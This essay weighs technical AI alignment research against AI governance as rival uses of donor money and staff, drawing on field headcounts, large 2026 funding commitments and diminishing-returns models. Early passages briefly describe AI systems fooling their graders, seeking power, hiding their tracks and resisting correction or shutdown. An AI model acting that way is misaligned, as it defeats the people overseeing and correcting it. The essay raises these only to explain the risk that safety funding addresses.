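# Technical alignment research and AI governance as competing uses of resources

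## The two kinds of work and the resources they share

Technical alignment research and AI governance are the two main kinds of work to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do. AI governance covers the laws, agreements, standards and company rules on who may build AI, how fast and under what conditions, along with the research and advocacy behind them. Both fields draw on the same small group of donors and, to some extent, the same people, so a grant or career devoted to one is often unavailable to the other.

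In the catastrophe in question, AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and people lose the ability to stop them. Developers train today's systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the system's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This goes wrong when the behaviour that scores well differs from what the developer wanted. For example, a system that fools its grader gets the same reward as one that did the task. A capable system with an unintended goal would also have a reason to keep people from correcting it or switching it off, since either would interfere with the goal.

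Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer one of the standard training methods while at OpenAI, joined the board of the company's controlling nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He considers this urgent because AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, so that each improvement supplies more and better researchers for the next. He thinks full automation of that research could take several months to several years. According to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), an Italian news report on the statement, he also argues that training for maximum reward could lead agents to seek power and hide their tracks, and that recent public evidence makes this more than theoretical. Other researchers expect the danger much later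 or doubt it altogether, and the choice between alignment research and governance arises only for people who take it seriously.

### What the work looks like

Christiano's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is an example of technical work on making systems do what developers intend. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Interpretability is an example of work on checking systems. Researchers trace what the numbers inside a trained network represent, hoping to catch problems such as a model giving an answer that its internal activity marks as false.

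On the governance side, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for companies that make general-purpose models. Inside OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee that Christiano joined oversees how the company manages risk.

A good deal of work involves both alignment research and governance. In capability testing, evaluators set a model tasks such as breaking into a computer network, to find out what it can do before it is released to the public. Engineers design the tests, but much of the value of the results depends on a law or company policy that attaches consequences to a bad score. Verifying international agreements also draws on both fields. If two countries promised to limit the size of their training runs, each would want a way to confirm that the other was complying, perhaps by counting chips or inspecting data centres. Developing these methods is a hardware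 and security problem, but their main use would be to support a treaty.

The two kinds of work overlap, and five organisations appear on both the technical and non-technical lists in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). They are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. McAleese splits the institute's staff into 50 technical and 25 non-technical. Together the five organisations account for about 175 of the roughly 1,100 people he counts, or one in six. He files the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research under technical work.

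### Which resources can move

Money is the easiest shared resource to move between technical research and governance. A foundation can fund an interpretability laboratory one month and a policy institute the next. But American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, and grantmakers who can judge a machine learning proposal may not know how to judge a legislative strategy.

Skilled people also move between the two kinds of work, but slowly, and some of their expertise doesn't carry over. Christiano went from training methods to advising the US government on AI standards and then to a board committee, and his technical background was presumably much of what made him useful in the later jobs. Most specialists would find the switch harder. An interpretability researcher who took up treaty drafting would have little relevant expertise, and a lawyer who took up interpretability would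 have even less. Managers, writers and founders of organisations lose less by switching, so the two kinds of work compete for them more directly. Whole organisations occasionally switch too. McAleese lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, as a ten-person technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as a five-person advocacy organisation that began the same year.

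Governance needs little computing power, so technical alignment research competes for it mainly with the development of more capable models. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's argument that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models. If so, a handful of companies own the computing power that matters most for technical work, and a donor cannot obtain it by moving money away from governance. Donors and governments can still buy smaller amounts for outside researchers.

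Political attention, meaning the time legislators and officials spend on an issue and the public interest that makes them spend it, goes mainly into governance. It also reaches technical research through public budgets, as with the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In February 2026, the British government described the fund as having more than £27 million and about 60 projects, in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some of that money came from companies and charities, but it took a government institute to gather it. Ministers can use their attention to fund research, but no amount of research funding guarantees that attention in return.

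Calendar time, unlike the other shared resources, is not divided between the two kinds of work, since researchers and negotiators can both use the same month. Governance might delay dangerous AI capabilities, giving safety work more time to advance before they arrive. People in the field call this "buying time", and it means governance may help technical research as well as compete with it for funding.

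So technical alignment research and AI governance compete directly for money and for people with general skills. Alignment research competes with product development for computing power, and governance competes with every other public issue for political attention.

### How many people

In 2022, McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 300 people working full time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical AI safety. His estimates for 2025 are about 600 and 500. His categories are slightly wider than the definitions above, since the technical list includes some AI security companies and the non-technical list includes advocacy groups and a project that supports whistleblowers.

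He listed every organisation he knew of, then checked its team page, LinkedIn and the names on its research. He calls the final figure for each "an intuitive guess", so the totals are good for orders of magnitude and not much more. The spreadsheets and the tables in the post differ slightly (604 active technical staff in one place, a column total of 645 in another that includes groups since closed), but the difference is unimportant.

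Some of the apparent growth in staff is probably due to better counting, because McAleese has said that the newer dataset includes more organisations. A rise in non-technical staff from 100 to 500 in three years is growth of about 71% a year, but the trend he fits to his own non-technical data is about 30% a year. For technical staff, growth is 26% a year by headcount and 21% by the fitted trend. Governance research has still clearly expanded, as the number of researchers he found with an AI governance tag on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

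Readers of the post mostly objected to the figures for the big laboratories. McAleese counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, which makes 90 people, or 15% of the technical total. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full time on safety, judging by published research agendas and outputs, and accepted that he could be missing many employees who work on safety some of the time. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by late 2026, so even allowing for a year's hiring, 40 looks low for a company that advertises safety as its purpose.

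Another commenter noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising with each revision, and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff in 2025. A change in McAleese's model weakens this inference, because the change alone raises the historical numbers. The old model assumed that an organisation grew steadily from a single person, while the new one assigns today's headcount to every year since the founding. An undercount at the laboratories still seems likely, and correcting it would increase technical work's share of the staff.

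If the fitted growth rates held for another year, the 2026 figures would be about 730 technical and 650 non-technical. These extrapolations may be too low, given the money that arrived in 2026.

### How much money

Coefficient Giving, a foundation backed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has long been a major funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to what it calls technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (programmes that recruit and train people). According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, partly because its staff expect transformative AI soon. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

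Several of the new grants are very large for the field. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million. Redwood Research, which studies how to use models safely when they might be trying to subvert their overseers, is due more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and so serves both kinds of work, is due $68 million over three years.

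The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is potentially far bigger. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), its chair, Bret Taylor, pledged at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". Model safety was one of three areas within AI resilience, alongside biosecurity and the effects of AI on children. Some months later, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, put its grants then nearing completion at more than $130 million. Cybersecurity had by then become a fourth area, and Zaremba gave no separate figure for model safety. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, or 3% of the pledge, but that is only an illustration.

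The amounts for other parts of the pledge are clearer. The foundation is giving more than $125 million for open health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The same report values the foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it a stake in OpenAI, so the pledge is well under 1% of what the foundation owns.

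More may come from Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or about $112 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, cautions that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, that the share price may fall, and that global health and animal welfare groups are courting the same donors. Nobody has said how much will go to AI safety of either kind.

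Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has projected about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy from AI wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this modelled figure depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. One per cent of it would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to its AI safety portfolio in 2025. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' value. Governance work has a further problem, because a rule that slowed the companies down could also shrink the fortunes that fund the people who campaigned for it.

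The split of this funding between technical work and governance is hard to determine. Coefficient Giving gives no governance total and does not make clear whether the $1 billion includes its policy grants. The OpenAI Foundation's model safety area combines basic research with independent testing and industry standards. The Alignment Project's £27 million clearly funds technical work, but it is a small sum. Headcount is the best available proxy, and it suggests that the technical share of the field fell from three-quarters in 2022 to a little over half in 2025. Technical work probably accounts for a larger share of spending than of staff, because technical researchers need computing power and earn salaries that compete with those at AI companies. These totals exclude AI companies' internal spending on safety and government spending on regulators.

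Money has also been growing faster than the supply of people. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 come to roughly $900,000 for every person in McAleese's 2025 count. The comparison is crude, since many of the grants run for several years and many of those people work for companies or governments. But it fits with what the foundation says, which is that staff time is the main limit on its giving and that there are more good projects than people available to work on them.

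One argument for funding both kinds of work is that each has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of a resource achieves less than the one before. Another claim is that governance can give researchers more time but cannot make AI systems safe by itself. Even if this is true, governance could deserve the larger share of the next billion dollars if time is what safety research lacks most.

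## Marginal value and diminishing returns

The marginal value of a field is the good that the next unit of a resource would do there. Its average value is all the good done so far divided by all the units spent. A donor choosing between alignment research and governance needs to know their marginal values, since nobody can redirect money that a field has already spent.

The average and marginal value of spending can differ greatly. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes a campaign in Bangladesh against lead chromate, a toxic pigment used to brighten turmeric. Researchers tested samples from markets and pressed suppliers to comply with the law, and the government fined offenders. The share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. The average dollar did a lot of good, but apart from funding occasional checks that the pigment had not come back, another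 million dollars in 2022 would have done almost none, because there was almost no contaminated turmeric left to remove.

Marginal value can also exceed average value. If a laboratory has spent $9 million on equipment and published nothing, the average value of its spending so far is zero, but the next $1 million, which pays for the experiment, may be worth a great deal. More often, marginal value declines as a field grows, because people tend to do the cheapest and most promising work first.

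### The law of logarithmic returns

In essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a rule of thumb for how fast returns diminish, which he calls the law of logarithmic returns:

B = k · log(R) + constant

Cotton-Barratt models the total benefit from a field as k ln(R), where R is everything invested in it so far and k measures how productive the field is. Each doubling of R adds the same benefit, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The marginal value is k/R, which halves whenever total investment doubles. Cotton-Barratt offers this model as a first approximation, and only for the middle part of a field's life.

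He derives it from Cotton-Barratt's picture of a field as a collection of separate problems. In this picture, the problems' difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude, with about the same number of problems at each order. Hard problems are worth no more on average than easy ones, and no solution is worth vastly more than the rest.

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million, and that each solution is worth one unit of benefit on average. Researchers who start with the cheapest problems get ten units for the first $1 million. The next ten units cost $10 million, and the ten after that cost $100 million. Total spending rises from $1 million to $11 million to $111 million, and each roughly tenfold increase adds ten units, so benefit grows roughly logarithmically with spending. The marginal value falls from ten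 units per million dollars to one, and then to a tenth.

The argument holds even if researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, because if they work on everything at once, the easy problems still get solved first. If they know each problem's difficulty and benefit, they can start with the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. Those ratios also vary by orders of magnitude, so the curve is again roughly logarithmic.

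Cotton-Barratt checked the case of complete ignorance in a spreadsheet. He took 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and spread resources evenly over all the unsolved ones. As total investment rose from 200 to 1,000 units, marginal value fell to about a quarter of its initial level, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. By then 81 problems were solved and all the effort was going into the remaining 19. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that this distortion matters much in practice, because real fields usually find new questions as they grow.

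Cotton-Barratt applies the law to lobbying for a range of related policy changes as well as to research. A campaign for AI legislation might win a reporting requirement with little effort, while a licensing system takes a hundred times as much. But the assumption that difficulty and benefit are unrelated is less plausible here, since companies will fight hardest against the rules that constrain them most. If the harder victories are also worth more, the returns to lobbying diminish more slowly than the law implies. Returns diminish faster than it implies in a field where the easiest steps bring the largest benefits.

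Alignment research might break a different assumption. If safety depends mostly on one central problem, such as checking the work of systems that are more capable than their overseers, then solving it could be worth far more than everything else in the field. For single problems, Cotton-Barratt has a version of the law that deals in probabilities. Someone who doesn't know a problem's difficulty even to the nearest order of magnitude can treat each doubling of total spending as equally likely to solve it. If x is the lowest plausible cost and y the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

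ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If a problem might cost anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion to solve, each doubling of spending within that range has about a 15% chance of solving it. If researchers have already spent $100 million without success, the next $1 million has about a 0.4% chance of solving it. Before the work begins, expected returns are logarithmic in spending, even though the problem will end up either solved or unsolved.

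### The evidence for the law

If a field's resources grow exponentially, their logarithm grows linearly, so under the law of logarithmic returns the benefits should too. This prediction is easier to check against history than the law itself.

In his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, and inferred that science has logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt reached the same law from theory before he came across Rescher's work, which makes the agreement more persuasive than if he had built the theory to fit Rescher's findings.

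His example from medicine is the number of newly approved drugs in the United States, which has been roughly linear over time even though resources have grown exponentially. He acknowledges that it is unclear how much of this is because companies have already developed the easy drugs. Stricter approval standards could produce a similar pattern.

He also points to experience curves, the pattern in many industries where each doubling of production cuts a product's cost by a fixed percentage. This follows from the law if effort on efficiency is proportional to production and if improvements multiply, so that two breakthroughs that each halve the cost would cut it to a quarter. Both assumptions are reasonable, but because the argument depends on them, experience curves support the law only indirectly.

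All of this evidence comes from science, medicine and industry, not lobbying. The case for logarithmic returns in governance therefore depends on the theoretical argument, including the assumption about difficulty and benefit, which looks doubtful for governance.

Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the law implies at the beginning of a field's life and lower near the end. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in new ones, where quadrupling the total would roughly double the number of first-rate contributors. It is uncertain how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress, but alignment research and AI governance are both young and small, so their returns may be diminishing more slowly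 than the law implies.

### Dividing a budget

Moving a dollar from one field to another increases the total good done if the dollar would do more good in the second field. As more money moves, marginal value falls in the field that receives it and rises in the field that loses it. The total stops increasing when the last dollar does the same good in each field, so that is the best division of a budget. The exception is that a field should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

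Take a budget of $400 million for technical research (T) and governance (G), with both amounts in millions, and suppose that

benefit = 3 · ln(T) + 1 · ln(G)

Suppose a funder splits $400 million between technical research and governance, spending T on the first and G on the second, and the marginal values are 3/T and 1/G. The 3, the 1 and the unit of benefit are invented for the example. The marginal values are equal when T is three times G, so technical research should get $300 million and governance $100 million.

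Now suppose the $400 million is split evenly. Moving $10 million from technical research to governance would lose 3 · ln(200/190), or about 0.154 units, and gain ln(210/200), or about 0.049. Moving $10 million the other way would gain 0.146 and lose 0.051, so technical research should get more. With $300 million for technical research and $100 million for governance, moving $10 million in either direction lowers the total good by less than 0.01 units. A donor who split the money evenly would need about $456 million to do as much good as the best division of $400 million.

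When the money is divided in the best way, the last million does the same amount of good in each field, even though technical research has three times as much funding. The larger budget already reflects the greater importance of technical research, so that importance is not a reason to give it all of the next grant. T and G are the totals from all sources, so an individual donor has to consider what others are already giving. A logarithmic formula favours giving every field something, so whether it justifies funding both fields is a further question.

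Oehlsen, who works at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, illustrates the same rule with two ways of saving children's lives. In 2019, malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancer killed about 7,420 in high-income countries. A year of preventive malaria drugs costs $5 to $6.50 per child. A funder would start with malaria and continue until another dollar spent on it saved no more lives than a dollar spent on childhood cancer. With enough money, the funder might support both but would give much more to malaria. Oehlsen notes that no existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point.

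Coefficient Giving applied this rule when it raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It also halved the standard for its other global health grants, so that each dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. One aim was to match GiveWell's standard, because if the two standards differed, moving money between the two sets of grants could do more good.

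These comparisons work because the foundation can convert health and income into a common unit. In 2021, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it used this method only for human welfare in its global health work. For the far future, it divided its money among different moral outlooks instead of trying to fit them all into one calculation. Alignment research and governance at least share a goal, so the natural common unit would be a reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but it is difficult to estimate how much a grant would reduce that chance.

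### Isoelastic returns

Open Philanthropy used a different curve for GiveWell's charities, an isoelastic model in which marginal value is proportional to R^(−η) and η sets how quickly returns diminish. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1, and extra money loses its value more slowly when η is lower.

The foundation set η at 0.375 for GiveWell's charities, which means that doubling their expected funding would reduce marginal value by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. In one case in Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet for comparing health programmes, marginal value is 800 times the benchmark at $1 billion a year. At $2 billion, it would be about 617 times the benchmark with η at 0.375, or 400 times under logarithmic returns. Slowly diminishing returns make sense for something like mosquito nets, since a charity that has supplied one district can do much the same in the next.

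This matters for the $400 million budget. Suppose again that, whenever the two fields have equal funding, the next dollar does three times as much good in technical research as in governance. The best split then depends heavily on η:

| η | Fall in marginal value when spending doubles | Technical research | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | $300 million | $100 million |
| 0.5 (square root) | 29% | $360 million | $40 million |
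| 0.375 | 23% | $380 million | $20 million |

When returns diminish more slowly, the better field can absorb much more money before it loses its advantage. So donors who agree about which field is more valuable could still disagree about whether the other should get a quarter of the money or a twentieth. Returns in young fields may also be closer to Wagner-Döbler's square root than to a logarithm, which would favour a more uneven split than in the standard example.

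The two fields could also have different values of η. If both have logarithmic returns, their shares stay the same as the budget grows. If one has a flatter curve, its share grows with the budget. Open Philanthropy expected this for GiveWell's charities, because its "prior" (a starting assumption, not presented as a measurement) was that research and advocacy, which depend more on people, have returns closer to logarithmic. This prior doesn't distinguish research from advocacy, and a donor choosing between alignment and governance would need that distinction. Technical research might have the flatter curve, since its funding can go to computing power as well as salaries, but that is a guess.

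*2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) announced $300 million for the year, up from $100 million in 2020. The model contributed to this increase, as did the foundation's growing assets and the higher value it placed on saving lives.

### Ideas get harder to find

Economists have studied diminishing returns in research more directly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review the methods, most of which use an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

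growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the research effort at a given time, and θ is a constant. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so the same effort produces slower growth. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.

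Erdil and colleagues report that evidence from Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors is consistent with ideas getting harder to find. They also cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time. If safety research is similar, doubling its funding for one year would achieve less than keeping the original funding for two years, which is one reason delaying dangerous AI might be valuable.

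This equation is closely related to Cotton-Barratt's law. If λ is 1 and β is positive, it implies that the logarithm of A eventually rises in proportion to the logarithm of cumulative research. So if each percentage improvement in technology is equally valuable, the returns to research are logarithmic, and k is 1/β.

### Measuring returns in alignment research and governance

The case studies by Erdil and colleagues cover American productivity, computer chess and other software. Cotton-Barratt's examples don't include AI safety either. None of this work includes a measured value of k or η for alignment research or AI governance, so applying its figures to either one means extrapolating from other fields.

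Measuring returns would require a record of the field's inputs and outputs. Jones's equation has three unknown constants, so researchers would need to know the level of progress on at least four dates, and on more to allow for noise. For medical research, Cotton-Barratt suggests a simpler calculation. If resources grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. Under logarithmic returns, a doubling of resources would add about 14 months.

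McAleese's headcounts could serve as a rough record of inputs to AI safety, but they depend on whom he includes. Erdil and colleagues warn that this choice matters most in new fields, where a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts so low. Researchers at AI companies who make models more obedient for commercial reasons may contribute to alignment without appearing in a count of safety staff. Spending on grants can double without doubling the amount of research, because some of the money may go to higher salaries and the newest recruit may be less productive than the average researcher.

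Output is harder to measure because the benefit that matters, a lower chance of catastrophe, can't be observed directly. Counting papers would measure activity and might reward a field for splitting its results into smaller pieces. Researchers could track how often models deceive their overseers in a fixed set of tests, but newer models may recognise the tests or fail in ways the tests don't cover. In governance, counting laws would treat a weak reporting rule and a strict licensing system as equal, and would credit advocates with laws that would have passed without their work.

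Even where the data are better, Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research input explained progress significantly better than assuming that input had no effect.

A donor can still use the rule of equal marginal values without knowing the whole curve, because the rule requires only an estimate of what the next grant would achieve in each field. One way to estimate this is to compare the best unfunded alignment project with the best unfunded governance project. The donor has to make the comparison separately for each scarce resource. For Coefficient Giving, where staff time is the main limit on AI safety grants, the most important comparison may be between the marginal values of an hour spent evaluating grants in each field.

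## Whether diminishing returns justify funding both

In May 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, published an essay titled "Shift Resources to Advocacy Now". One reader commented that technical research seemed more promising to many people. Safe AI is easier to sell than unsafe AI, so companies would adopt an alignment solution if it didn't cost too much, whereas advocates of regulation would have to out-lobby an industry that was raising hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader found neither this argument nor Green-Lowe's conclusive, and thought that if humanity has several chances of survival, people should fund all of them. Few people have the skills for both kinds of work, so in the reader's view the choice was mostly about money, and donors would have to allow for diminishing returns.

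Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research. He objected to the balance within governance between people who study policy and people who press politicians to adopt it. The reader agreed, and neither pursued the question of whether several chances of survival all deserve funding.

### Researchers and advocates

In the preceding essay of the series, Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He sorted people by job title, using LinkedIn and the websites of the organisations he knew. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff counted as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to the work they supported. He left out government employees, most academics, technical alignment researchers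 and groups that mainly recruit or raise funds.

Green-Lowe was confident that the true ratio, by his method, was between 3 and 4. He shared the underlying list only on request, so most readers couldn't check how he had sorted people. He also left out his own staff of ten, because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. To allow for researchers who lobby part-time, he assumed that every researcher spends a tenth of their time lobbying and is half as effective at it as a professional. That gave about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still almost three to one.

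He thinks the ratio should be reversed, because policy research helps only when people use it. A surveyor is valuable to a building crew of a thousand, but a crew of two would build more houses if both were carpenters. Likewise, a paper comparing policies changes nothing unless someone drafts a bill, an advocate takes it to legislators and the legislators pass it.

A lopsided ratio can still be the best one, as in the earlier example, where the best division of a $400 million budget was three to one. Green-Lowe's argument therefore also depends on the claim that the next advocate would do more good than the next researcher, and he raises the possibility that the difference is tenfold. If returns are logarithmic, a tenfold difference at his headcounts would make advocacy about 2.8 times as productive a field as governance research, and the best division of the same 258 people would be about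 189 advocates and 69 researchers.

### The argument in four premises

Funding both alignment research and governance gives two chances to prevent a catastrophe, but it also makes alignment research less likely to succeed, so having more chances doesn't by itself justify splitting the budget. Suppose that success in either would prevent the catastrophe, that the two succeed or fail independently, and that alignment research has a 40% chance of success with the whole budget and a 30% chance with half. If governance has a 15% chance with the other half, splitting the budget gives a 40.5% chance that at least one succeeds, which is slightly better than 40%. If governance has only a 10% chance, splitting gives 37%, which is worse.

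A fuller argument for funding both has four premises:

- Both kinds of work reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- Each has diminishing returns.
- Neither is so much better at the start that it deserves the whole budget.
- Funders can move resources between them.

If all four are true, a funder should give only to the better field until another dollar there does no more good than the first dollar would in the other field. After that, the funder should give to both.

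People often state the argument as if diminishing returns were enough. They aren't, as an example shows. Let T be spending on technical research and G spending on governance, both in millions of dollars, and suppose that

benefit = 10 · ln(1 + T/100) + 1 · ln(1 + G/100)

Both fields have diminishing returns. If T and G are the millions of dollars spent on technical research and governance, the marginal value of technical research is 10/(100 + T), which starts at 0.1 units per million dollars, and the marginal value of governance is 1/(100 + G), which starts at 0.01. Technical research remains the better use of money until its marginal value falls to 0.01, when T reaches 900. A funder with less than $900 million should therefore spend it all on technical research.

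| Budget | Technical research | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 |
| $900 million | $900 million | $0 |
| $2 billion | $1.9 billion | $100 million |
| $5 billion | $4.63 billion | $370 million |

With $400 million, the best choice gives 16.1 units of benefit. Moving $100 million of that to governance would reduce the total to 14.6.

A purely logarithmic formula, such as 10 · ln(T) + ln(G), would have given governance about $36 million of the $400 million. The marginal value of governance spending is then 1/G, which is infinite when G is zero, so a formula of this kind gives every field some money, however unimportant the field is. Nobody believes the first dollar spent on governance was infinitely valuable, and Cotton-Barratt's law doesn't cover a field's earliest stage.

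The formula with the 1s also describes logarithmic returns when earlier donors have already spent $100 million on each field and T and G are new money, which is closer to a real donor's situation. So even if returns are logarithmic, it doesn't follow that every new budget should be split.

The $900 million figure assumes a tenfold gap between the value of the first dollar spent in each field. If the gap were threefold, a funder should start on governance after $200 million. The argument for funding both therefore depends on the gap being modest relative to the budget, and nobody has measured the gap. The argument gets stronger as a field's funding grows. In 2015, a funder with a few million dollars might reasonably have ignored the less promising field, but the same opinion of the two fields could justify funding both now that Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion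 in a year.

### Turning money into people

Few specialists can switch between the two kinds of work, so moving resources mostly means directing new money and new recruits.

Green-Lowe thinks funding can bring in new advocates fairly quickly. A recruiting firm will find and screen candidates for about 20% of a new employee's salary, and researchers could retrain as advocates. Experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages, so they are reluctant to join a group that depends on six-month or twelve-month grants. He expects more of them to join if donors commit for several years.

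The history of Green-Lowe's own group suggests that spending on advocacy has diminishing returns. He took all of 2024 to hire a team of ten, partly because his budget was small and uncertain. The group ran out of money and closed soon after he wrote the series. A former colleague reported that several people saw hiring too quickly as its biggest mistake. Some employees had been badly matched to their roles, and the group lacked technical expertise. Doubling the budget of every advocacy organisation, which Green-Lowe recommends as a start, would probably produce less than twice as much good advocacy.

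### Small donors

Even if the field as a whole should support both kinds of work, an individual donor usually has no reason to. The economist Steven Landsburg made the general argument in *Giving your all* (Slate, 1997). He imagines someone who plans to give $100 to the aid charity CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If this person heard that a stranger had just given CARE $100, they wouldn't switch to the cancer charity. Their own $100 does the same for CARE as the stranger's, so it shouldn't make them switch either. Whichever charity was the best use of the first $100 is still the best use of the second.

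In the earlier example, technical research is worth 3 · ln(T) and governance ln(G). If other donors have given $250 million to technical research and $150 million to governance, the next dollar does 1.8 times as much good in technical research. A gift of $10,000 to technical research would reduce its marginal value by just 0.004%, and the gap would close only after another $200 million. A donor with less than that should therefore give everything to technical research, even though the field as a whole needs both.

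GiveWell (2007) gave the same advice about medical charities, except for gifts large enough to run into diminishing returns. It also explained why the analogy with investment fails. Investors diversify because losing their last $100,000 would hurt them much more than losing the $100,000 before it, but the people a charity helps gain nothing from the variety of a donor's gifts.

The argument is weaker for gifts to small organisations. A field may be large enough to absorb $100,000 without any change in its marginal value, while a five-person group within it may have only one vacancy to fill. *On not diversifying charity*, a forum post, accepts this exception but guesses that splitting is rarely worthwhile unless the donor provides more than a third of a charity's donations. A commenter on the post would set the limit much lower, at around $10,000 for a small organisation. Neither figure is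 based on data. Even after filling the vacancy, a donor may find that the next best group is in the same field.

Many small donors who reason alike could together have the same effect as one large donor. If ten thousand people decide that governance is slightly better and give it everything, they may push its marginal value well below that of technical research. This is more of a problem if everyone follows the same recommendation in the same month than if they give at different times and can see where earlier money went, because later donors can then favour whichever field has received too little.

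Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, concludes that the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations apply to large grantmaking institutions, not typical individuals. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* lists some reasons that could also apply to individuals, such as getting better information from the groups they support, but these have little to do with diminishing returns.

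### Splitting as a hedge

Donors may also want to split their money because they don't know which field will succeed. A donor who maximises expected value has already accounted for this uncertainty by weighing each outcome by its probability, and should still choose the field with the higher marginal value. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) argues that other attitudes to risk are also rational, and that some of them favour splitting.

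In Buchak's example, a donor has $200 to divide between two charities. Each $100 adds two units of good if the charity is effective and one if it isn't. Suppose exactly one charity is effective, and each is equally likely to be the one. Giving everything to one charity produces either two or four units, and giving $100 to each produces three for certain. The expected value is three either way, but a risk-avoidant donor gives the chance of the extra two units less weight than its probability. If the weight is the probability squared, as in one of Buchak's illustrations, concentrating the money is worth 2 + 0.25 · 2, or 2.5 units, to this donor, while splitting it is worth three.

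Alignment research will probably prove the better investment if alignment is tractable, and governance that stops or slows development will if alignment is nearly impossible. Snowden's reply to funding both out of caution is that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others.

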